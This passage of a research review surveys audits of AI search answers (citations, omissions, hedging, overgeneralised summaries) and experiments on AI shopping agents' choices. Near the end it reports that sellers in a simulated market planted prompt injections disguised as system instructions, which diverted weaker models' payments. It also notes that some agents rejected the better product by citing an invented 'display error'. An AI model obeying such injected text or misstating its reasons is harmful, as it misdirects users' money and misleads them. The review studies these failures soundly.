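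Both larger audits could therefore be right about what they measured. If the ratings Aral and colleagues used covered few social media platforms, their audit mostly compared news sites with other news sites, and overviews may do slightly worse in that comparison. Xu and colleagues compared overviews with a page that was half social media. Google may also have changed its system between November 2025 and March 2026, or it may choose sources differently outside the United States.

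To settle the matter, researchers would need to run one set of everyday and trending queries on the same days in several countries, score the same links on both teams' scales, report social media separately, and show how the result changes with position on the page. Scoring individual pages would also help, because many sites have no rating. An easier first step would be to apply each team's scale to the other's data. Xu and colleagues have released their data, and Aral and colleagues say they are doing the same. Until then, the best estimate for the United States is that an AI Overview's sources are about as credible as the first five ordinary links.

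The findings on political leaning also seem to conflict, but they are compatible. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer left-leaning sites than Google's ordinary results, and more centrist and right-leaning ones. An earlier audit, *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), found that AI search systems mostly cited high-quality news sources and that their sources leaned left. A system's sources can lean left overall, but less so than Google's ordinary results.

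### Cited pages that AI wrote

Credibility ratings don't show whether a person or an AI wrote a page. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) examined the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited when asked 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through their ordinary web interfaces. Of the 26,266 different pages cited, 19,154 had text that could be extracted and run through Pangram, a commercial tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classified 3,056 of these, about 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

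The accuracy of these figures depends on the detector, Pangram. It made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts that Allaham and Diakopoulos prepared, but it classified as human about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. The researchers therefore treat 16% as a minimum. That is reasonable if Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI, but the human texts in the test all dated from before 2022, when few people used AI to polish their drafts. The researchers also looked for disclosures on 200 of the flagged pages and found none, so they could not independently confirm the results.

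Allaham and Diakopoulos did not run the detector on ordinary search results for the same questions. The web now contains a lot of AI-written text, so AI search may cite no more of it than ordinary search returns. An AI-written page can also be accurate. The particular danger is that an answer and its source could contain the same AI error, so that checking the citation would seem to confirm it.

### Whether the cited pages support the answer

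Grossman and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of early AI search engines by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, which found that 25% of citations did not support the sentence they accompanied.

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025 by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism in Columbia Journalism Review, tested eight AI search tools on ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. The testers gave each tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 responses. Grok 3 produced 154 links that led to error pages.

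The task was unusual, since few people use a chatbot to trace a passage they already have. The testers also favoured ordinary search by choosing excerpts that Google could find within its first three results. They ran each query only once, and some publishers blocked the tools' crawlers. The companies have since released new models. The test is good evidence that AI search tools in early 2025 tended to give a wrong answer rather than none, but it is a poor guide to how often their citations fail today.

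In the closest later comparison, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of chatbots' answers rather than their citations. In February 2026 they gave six chatbots 2,100 questions based on that day's reporting by six regional BBC services. The best systems scored over 90% on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was lower in Hindi and dropped sharply when a question contained a small false assumption, according to *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). A chatbot can pick the right option without citing the right article, so these scores do not show that the citation problem has gone away.

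Xu and colleagues provide the best recent figures for AI Overviews. They checked 98,020 claims and gave each one of five labels:

| Label | What the cited pages contain | Example from an overview | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A direct statement of the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support in broader terms | The time the Oscars would end | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Conflicting statements | The year of Dan Levy's first film as director | 1.4% |
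| Incorrect | A contradiction | Artemis II orbits the Moon (a cited page said it would only loop around it) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Nothing about the claim | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival | 7.0% |

In total, 4.1% of claims conflicted with at least one cited page, and a further 7.0% did not appear in any cited page. Xu and colleagues call the second group "omission", meaning that the claim is missing from the cited pages, not that the overview left something out.

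The 11% total may be too high. The program did not read social media or video pages, so it marked a claim as omitted if the only support was in, say, a YouTube video. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the total would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also caused problems because the cited pages had often changed by the time the program read them.

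The method counts a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview contains it, even if the link next to the sentence leads somewhere else. The share of claims supported by the link next to them could therefore be lower.

The results also look worse when counted by answer instead of by claim. Only 41.9% of the overviews had full support for every claim, and the rest contained at least one claim that was unsupported or in conflict with a source. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 medical audit by Kevin Wu and colleagues in which between 50% and 90% of responses lacked full support from their sources. Much of the difference between that range and the 11% figure comes from counting whole responses.

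Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%, though only 74 overviews were about health. Xu and colleagues also found little relation between the credibility of the sources and whether they supported the claims, so a link to a respected site is weak evidence that the sentence citing it is right.

Whether a cited source supports a claim does not determine whether the claim is true. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues saw an AI Overview that named Paul as the winner. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account supported that claim.

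Unsupported claims also take the longest to check. A reader can confirm a supported claim by finding it on one page, but would have to read all the sources, typically eight, to establish that a claim appears in none of them.

### What regulators have done

Regulators have so far acted mainly on behalf of publishers, who lose visits when people read the overview and don't click. On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI search features and to credit the content it uses with clear links. Google has until early March 2027 to comply. The European Commission opened a competition investigation in 2025 into Google's use of online content for AI. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that Google announced an opt-out for publishers in June 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported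 in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that the Commission then asked publishers about it, with replies due by 28 August. In October five French publisher groups added a complaint, and Rijo notes that fines could reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue. These measures could change what auditors find. When Xu and colleagues collected their data, publishers could keep their pages out of AI Overviews only with controls that also affected their ordinary search listings. If many now use a separate opt-out, overviews will have a different set of pages to cite.

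## Audits of what AI answers leave out

Xu and colleagues checked the claims that appeared in AI Overviews, so an overview could pass their test and still omit a warning the reader needed. An answer can leave out sources, qualifications, dissenting views or the reader's own circumstances. For example, an answer about sertraline and St John's wort might leave out the hospital leaflet, the advice on how long to wait between the two, or the disagreement between pages about the danger. It might also be the same for a user of 80 as for a user of 30.

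### The liver test incident

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews were giving misleading health information. One example was the query "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the overview gave many numbers with little context and did not account for a patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age.

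In early 2025, the British Liver Trust (2026), a charity, noticed a problem with the normal ranges that AI overviews gave for liver tests. It warned that the true range can be very different, so people with serious liver disease might think their result was normal and skip a follow-up appointment. Its advice on using AI describes one overview that seemed to apply to everyone having the test but was certain to be correct only for men tested at one hospital in the United States.

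A person can have normal results and still have serious liver disease, as the charity's Vanessa Hebditch pointed out in The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*. The overviews also omitted this warning, which applies to every reader, and matching the range to the patient's age and sex would not have supplied it.

Google removed the overviews for this query and for a similar one about liver function tests. A spokesperson said that the company's clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. The spokesperson also said that Google works on broad improvements where overviews miss context. At first, overviews still appeared for reworded queries such as "lft reference range". Several hours later they no longer appeared for those either, but Google still offered AI Mode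 for them, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026).

Google and the charity could both be right. Each number may have been correct for some laboratory and come from a reputable page. If so, the overview would have passed a check of its individual claims. The fault was that it could mislead a patient whose results came from a different laboratory.

### Deciding what a complete answer contains

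Any good answer leaves out most of what its sources contain, so auditors need a standard for what it should include before they can count omissions. Researchers have compared answers with the cited pages, the text the model was summarising, a second answer to the same query, and the judgement of experts. The results depend heavily on which standard they choose.

Harm to readers would be a more direct standard, but hardly anyone can observe it. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance hurts someone, no record exists outside the platform and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. In November 2026 the British Liver Trust, now called Liver UK (2026), joined other health charities in asking the UK government for safety standards for AI health information and monitoring of its effect on patients.

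### Pages that an answer cites but hardly uses

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI answers with the pages they cited. The researchers took 11,000 real Google queries from a public collection, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, and ran them through ordinary Google search, AI Overviews, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with and without web search. They later added Perplexity's search, paired with a Grok model. The results are a poor guide to what ChatGPT users see today, because GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 and the researchers used it through OpenAI's developer tools. The queries date from around 2018.

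The systems drew on different pools of sites. Huang and colleagues listed the 100 domains each system cited most often and calculated the Jaccard similarity between the lists. The similarity between AI Overviews and ordinary Google results was 0.68. For GPT-4o-mini with search, it was only 0.24 with AI Overviews and 0.25 with ordinary results, and for Perplexity it was 0.35 and 0.38. The 0.68 is much higher than the 0.18 that Grossman and colleagues found because their study compared the pages returned for each query, and two systems that often cite the same sites can still cite different pages for a particular question.

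Social media and forums made up 13.4% of the domains in ordinary search results and 8.5% of those in AI Overviews, but only 0.1% of those that GPT-4o-mini cited. Encyclopedias and other reference works made up 27.3% of the domains GPT-4o-mini cited, compared with about 10% for AI Overviews. Someone looking for other patients' experiences of a drug would therefore have found few or none among GPT-4o-mini's sources.

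A cited page may still contribute little to the text. To measure this, Huang and colleagues split each answer into single claims, about 15 or 16 on average, for 1,100 queries per system. They divided every cited page into passages of roughly 100 words, and a language model estimated the probability that each passage supported each claim. For every claim they kept the page's best passage, then averaged:

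coverage of a page = average, over the answer's claims, of the highest probability that any passage on the page supports the claim

A second measure shows how unevenly an answer uses its sources:

unevenness = average distance between each page's coverage and the mean for that answer

Suppose an answer cites three pages with coverage of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5, and the unevenness, or average distance from the mean, is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.2. In the audit, unevenness averaged 0.177 for AI Overviews and 0.164 for GPT-4o-mini with search. The difference was not statistically significant on the 338 queries for which both systems had a usable score.

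Some kinds of page had consistently higher or lower coverage than the other pages cited in the same answer. The table gives the difference in percentage points:

| Kind of page | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 | +9.6 |
| Government | −4.2 | −3.5 | −4.6 |
| Social media and forums | Too few to measure | −22.1 | Too few to measure |
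| Negative in tone | −3.7 (not significant) | −13.8 | −10.1 |
| Under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 | −14.4 |

Average coverage in AI Overviews was about 45%, so a forum page typically supported less than a quarter of the answer's claims. Huang and colleagues conclude that the links in an overview can make its text seem to draw on a wider variety of sources than it does.

Huang and colleagues' method exaggerates some of these gaps because it scores each page by its best-matching passage, and a long page has more passages that could match well. When they reran a sample using each page's average passage instead, the shortfall for short pages in AI Overviews shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1. Wikipedia articles are often long and forum posts often short, so the same problem could account for part of Wikipedia's advantage and part of the forums' shortfall, but they report the rerun only for page length.

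Coverage is also an indirect measure of omission, because it measures how much of the answer a page supports, not how much of the page the answer includes. If an answer leaves out the serotonin warning from a leaflet, the leaflet gets the same score as if it had never contained one. Huang and colleagues take the lower average coverage for AI Overviews (0.447, compared with 0.500 for GPT-4o-mini with search) as a sign that overviews capture less of their sources. But overviews cited nearly twice as many pages, and coverage per page tends to be lower when an answer spreads its claims over more pages.

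### Fewer words of doubt

Huang and colleagues also counted hedging words and words of certainty, such as "always" and "never". The abstract of their paper states that search reduces hedging by up to 60% "while preserving confidence language". Their own figures show that words of certainty became rarer too:

| | GPT-4o-mini without search | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
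| Average length in words | 87 | 140 | 83 | 190 |
| Hedging words, share of text | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Certainty words, share of text | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% | Not reported |
| Hedging words per answer (approximate) | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 4.1 |

Compared with GPT-4o-mini without search, hedging fell by 40% with search and by 60% in AI Overviews. Words of certainty also fell, by 30% and 50% respectively. Because hedging fell further, the balance shifted towards certainty.

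The last row, which multiplies the average length by the share, shows that GPT-4o-mini used about as many hedging words per answer with search as without it. Its answers were longer with search, so the share fell by 40%. The 60% figure compares Google's overviews with an OpenAI model, so it can't separate the effect of searching from differences between the two companies' models and house styles. Perplexity's answers, which also used search, hedged almost as much as GPT-4o-mini did without it.

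Less hedging may be appropriate when a search has found the answer. For example, a model should hedge less about who sang a song when it has retrieved the album's page than when it relies on incomplete recall from training. Huang and colleagues did not compare the answers' hedging with that of the cited pages or with how often the answers were right, so their study does not show that the answers were overconfident.

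### Conclusions that lose their limits

Qualifications also include limits on the people, doses and time periods a finding applies to. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested whether models keep these limits. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

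A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without a number or quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one study found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. A summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the dose, the duration, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index.

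The next table shows what share of the 100 medical abstracts, and of the models' summaries of them, contained at least one broad conclusion. Some models also received a prompt telling them not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Generation | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | – | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | Older | 19% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Older | 34% | 46% |
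| GPT-4 Turbo | Older | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | Older | 51% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Newer | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Newer | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Newer | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | Newer | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | Newer | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | Newer | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy had the opposite effect on every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. In the raw figures, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew broad conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance in the full analysis.

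People who summarise research also leave out its limits, so the researchers compared some of the models with *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts summarise medical articles for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. That doesn't mean broad conclusions were 4.85 times as common; if 25% of the experts' summaries had one, for example, about 62% of the models' summaries would. The experts were a demanding comparison, and a university press office might have drawn broad conclusions more often than they did.

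Peters and Chin-Yee defined a broad conclusion so strictly that a change of tense could count as an overgeneralisation. One study found that coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats, and they counted a summary that said it "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would be misled by that. Turning a finding into a recommendation is more serious, but it was rare. With a plain request, the older models each did it in only three to six of their 200 summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee also judged summaries against the original text without asking whether the text's own conclusions were justified.

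Their broad conclusions often contained words such as "may" or "suggests", so an answer can keep hedging words and still omit important limits. A count like Huang and colleagues' would not detect this.

The researchers suggest that training may be partly responsible, because the people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, but they did not test this. They found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower when they set the models' temperature, which controls how random the text is, to zero instead of 0.7. Chatbot users usually can't change that setting. The newest models in the study date from early 2025 and companies have since replaced them, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

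### Disagreement and missing warnings

A reader who gets one smooth answer has no sign that another source disagrees. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, could observe some of this disagreement because Google sometimes shows an AI Overview on the same page as a featured snippet, an older kind of answer box that quotes a passage from a single website. They ran 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care, and got an AI Overview for 84%, a featured snippet for 33% and both for 22%.

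When the overview and the snippet both appeared, human reviewers judged them inconsistent in 33% of cases. The figure rose to 41% for the text that Google highlights, which a hurried reader is most likely to see. On about a third of these pages, then, the overview left out a conflicting answer that Google's own systems had found, and a reader who saw only the overview would not have known. The reviewers' judgments don't establish which answer was wrong, and the rate could be higher or lower on pages without a snippet.

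Hu and colleagues also found that medical safeguards, such as advice to see a doctor, appeared in 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of featured snippets. Yet 97% of the overviews were relevant to the query, so an answer can address the question and still omit the caution that a doctor or midwife might add.

The 89% of overviews without a safeguard were not necessarily unsafe, because the queries included requests for definitions and questions about when things happen, many of which need no warning. A fairer figure than the 11% would cover only queries for which clinicians agree that a safeguard is necessary. A stock line telling every reader to consult a doctor would also raise the score to 100% without adding anything specific.

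In their audit, Hu and colleagues also found no evidence that AI Overviews echo the slant of a question, after controlling for its topic and type. Earlier researchers had worried that AI search does this, for example by giving alarming answers when asked whether a food is "unsafe" in pregnancy and comforting ones when asked whether it is "safe".

### Missing context in news answers

AI answers about the news can omit the background needed to understand an event, or present one side's opinion as fact. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news.

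The EBU reports that journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. They found serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

The study treats context as a separate criterion, but many reports quote only the 45% figure, which combines every kind of fault. An answer with all the necessary background and one wrong attribution counts towards that figure, so it doesn't measure how often answers omit context. Judging context takes more discretion than checking a quotation. A journalist who has followed a story for months may notice missing background that a reader asking for an election date doesn't need. Broadcasters also compete with these assistants for audiences, which gives them a reason to be strict.

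AI answers about news seem to have improved during 2025. The EBU and BBC report that the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the BBC's two rounds of testing. Newer figures are hard to find. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results.

### The case for short answers

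An answer that included every source, limit and objection would be as long as the pages it replaced. People who ask a quick question usually want a quick answer. Experiments can test whether they learn less from one than from reading several pages. Menczer lists benefits of AI health answers, including plain language, availability at any hour and better access for people who struggle with the language or with reading. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can make science easier to understand.

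Adding material can also hide important information. A warning may be harder to find at the end of a thorough answer, or among ten others, than in a short answer.

Length is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer is complete enough. The liver overview was full of numbers, but two more sentences would have dealt with much of the charity's complaint, one advising readers to compare their result with their own laboratory's range and the other warning that a normal result doesn't rule out liver disease. Neither sentence requires the system to know anything about the reader. A short query rarely includes a person's age, sex or medical history, but an answer can still name the circumstances that would change it, and a chatbot can ask about them.

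Auditors could apply the same test. Before seeing the answers to a query, clinicians or other experts would agree on the two or three facts most likely to change what a reader does. The auditors would then count how many answers include them. Experts would still disagree about some of the facts, but they would have to state their standard first, and a short answer could get full marks if it included the chosen facts.

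## Experiments on how AI agents choose from a list

An AI answer usually cites several pages, but an agent that buys something may show its user only one product. Researchers study how agents choose by giving them the same list many times and changing the order, labels or wording.

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a sleep supplement that is safe with sertraline. If the agent tends to pick whatever is in the top-left corner, the shop partly makes the choice by how it arranges the page, and the user sees only the product in the basket. People who browse for themselves also favour the top of a page, but they can see that there is more below.

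### The ACES mock shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES. They copied real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and each page showed eight products in two rows of four. An AI agent received a screenshot and a request to find a good product for someone with no particular requirements. It explained its reasoning and put one product in the basket.

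The researchers generated 500 random versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the products and changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also put a "Sponsored" tag on one to four products, an "Overall Pick" tag (an endorsement from the shop) on another, and a tag such as "Only 3 Remaining" on a product with neither. Because the products were placed at random, position was unrelated to quality, and any effect of position on the choice came from the agent. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made nearly 4,000 choices.

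To separate the influences, the researchers fitted a conditional logit, a standard economic model of choice. It gives every product a score, called its utility, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

P(j) is the chance that the agent picks product j, and U_j is that product's score. The exponential function, exp, makes every score positive. The sum Σ exp(U_k) covers all eight products on the page, so the chances add up to 1. The score itself has several parts:

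U_j = position + tags + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

The researchers estimated a, b and c from the agents' choices, along with the values of each position and tag. The full model also includes a random term for factors they did not measure, and the formula for P(j) follows from the distribution they assumed for that term. Each position's value is the sum of a row value and a column value. The bottom row and the fourth column are set to zero, and the other row and column values are relative to them.

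### What a place on the page is worth

If GPT-4.1 were shown eight identical products in two rows of four, it would pick the top-left one about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4% of the time. Without a position effect, each would get 12.5%. These percentages are calculated from how much each position adds to a product's score. The top row adds 1.045 relative to the bottom row, and the first three columns add 1.122, 0.019 and −0.013 relative to the fourth. The probability of picking a product is proportional to the exponential of its total score.

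The same calculation for all three models gives very different maps of the page:

| Place | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
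| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

A seller in the top-left corner would do very well with GPT-4.1 and no better than average with the other two. Users of different agents could therefore get different products from the same page for reasons unrelated to what they asked for.

The models still favoured certain positions when Allouah and colleagues supplied the products as a plain text list, so the preference did not come from how the models read screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4 was about seven times as likely to pick the first item as an identical item in eighth place. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first item, by a factor of about three, while Gemini favoured the third.

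Real shops usually try to put relevant products first, so an agent that knows little else could reasonably favour products near the top. In ACES the order was random, so rank was no guide to relevance, but the agents had no way of knowing that.

### Tags, ratings and small differences

The next table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
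|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" tag, text list | 5.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% (not significant) |
| "Overall Pick" tag, text list | 58.4% | 55.6% | 72.7% |

The agents marked down products tagged "Sponsored", but only slightly on the web page. Advertisers usually get a better position along with the tag, and for GPT-4.1 the top row adds about four times as much to a product's score as the tag takes away. The shop's endorsement had a much larger effect. The shop decides which product to endorse, so it could use endorsements to steer agents towards its most profitable products.

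Other tests suggest that agents do not reliably resist sponsors. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) describes a Princeton and University of Washington study of flight bookings, in which 15 of 23 models favoured a costlier sponsored flight in more than half of cases. In that study the platform's interests conflicted with the user's, whereas in ACES nobody gave the agent a reason to favour sponsors. This may explain the different results, since a model could discount a sponsored label on someone else's page and still serve the company that deploys it.

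Allouah and colleagues also tested pages with one objectively best choice. When eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 15% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. Some models' responses identified the better listing but rejected it, attributing a lower price to a "display error" or stating a preference for the standard option. Errors were less common when the differences were larger.

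*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compared people with 17 models over more than 80,000 trials, whereas ACES had no human comparison group. The models reacted more strongly than people to ratings, prices and persuasive nudges. For 14 of the models, a higher rating raised the chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points in the main condition. Relying on ratings this way is a poor method of finding good products if customer ratings often match objective quality badly, as earlier research on human shoppers suggests.

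### Telling an agent to ignore position

Allouah and colleagues added an instruction not to be influenced by a product's position. In another version, they also told the agent that the user was price sensitive. The table shows each agent's chance of picking a product in the top row divided by its chance of picking an identical one directly below it.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
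|---|---|---|---|
| Standard request | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Ignore position | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Ignore position; user is price sensitive | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

A figure of 1 would mean no preference between the rows. For Claude Sonnet 4, most of the effect remained after the first instruction. Allouah and colleagues report no significant change, although their standard errors suggest a small real reduction.

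Stating a preference had a larger effect. It made the agents far more sensitive to price and, for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, almost eliminated the advantage of an "Overall Pick" tag. Position may therefore matter most when the user says little about what they want. A user who wants a fair comparison would probably do better to name a budget or a requirement than to warn the agent about bias.

Position effects can also change without the user's knowledge. During the study, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, but the new version was about 1.8 times as likely to pick from the top row. Although the listings were the same, the most popular office lamp and toilet paper also changed, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points.

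### Newer models and competing offers

All three ACES models date from 2025. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues name GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview in a later poster with the same title. They report the same general pattern: position effects that differ between models, a penalty for sponsored products and a gain from the shop's promotion. The poster gives no coefficients, so it doesn't show whether the effects have shrunk.

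*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 sessions by five models with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people, and rank had a smaller effect on which listings they inspected. People inspected listings less often the lower they ranked, while the agents inspected those in the middle least. This matches a known weakness of language models, which tend to use information in the middle of a long text less than information at either end.

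In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) used a simpler two-product test and also found that models chose the first-listed product more often. They left one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, out of their comparisons between models because position influenced its choices so strongly. They also warn that putting each product first half the time can hide this preference, because an agent that always picks the first product will then choose each one 50% of the time.

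Agents may also negotiate with other agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which customers' assistants searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The largest version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

In one test, the search returned three identical businesses in different orders. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, but a small model, Qwen3-4B, picked the third business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. The order in which offers arrived had a much larger effect. Across the models, assistants accepted the first offer in 60–100% of cases and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first.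 GPT-4.1, the least affected model, accepted the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13%.

GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column in ACES but showed little preference for any position in Magentic Marketplace's search results. Position effects seem to depend on the task as well as the model. In the marketplace, an assistant could contact several businesses before choosing, so replying first may have mattered more than being listed first. Accepting the first suitable offer is sensible when offers are similar, but it rewards businesses for speed, and the customer can miss a better deal that arrives moments later.

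More choice also made the results worse. Bansal and colleagues measured the benefit to customers as the value of a purchase, counted only if it met all their requirements, minus its price. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses however many they saw, so an agent that can scan a long list may not compare everything on it.

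### Sellers who write for agents

If agents have predictable preferences, sellers can tailor their listings to those preferences. Website owners already tailor their pages to appear in AI answers, a practice known as generative engine optimisation.

Allouah and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one product's features and its competitors' sales, and asked it to write a better title without inventing features. They then tested AI buyers on the same 200 shuffled pages with the old and new titles. The new titles raised market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, while the best one added 23.6 points.

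In one rewrite, GPT-4.1 moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" nearer the front of a leather desk pad's title and added "Large", having written that a size claim would attract buyers "if true". The pad's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, but by only 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 with Gemini. Only one seller in each category changed its title, so the experiment didn't test what happens when every seller does, and the gains might then cancel out.

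Buecheler and colleagues measured the effect of such wording in money. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For six kinds of wording, the model chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A claim such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers" may tell a buyer something useful if it is true. But one of the largest effects came from describing the same fact in two ways, "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" for one product and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" for the other.

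Text outside the seller's own page can also sway an agent. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested 19 techniques that writers of comparison articles use to influence readers. Rewriting an article with these techniques changed how all seven tested models, including GPT-5.4, ranked the products, even though the product specifications stayed the same.

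Some sellers may go further and lie to the agent or try to take control of it. In Magentic Marketplace, businesses inserted fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors, and text disguised as a system instruction to choose them (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Better models can apparently resist crude attacks, but the comparison-article results suggest that ordinary marketing language can still sway them.

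### What a mock shop leaves out

According to slides about ACES by Allouah and colleagues, their agent did not read reviews, scroll through further pages or go back to compare two products again. It had no information about the user's past purchases, and it stated its choice instead of clicking through to pay. An agent that could open product pages might correct a poor initial judgment, or it might never open the pages of products lower on the list.

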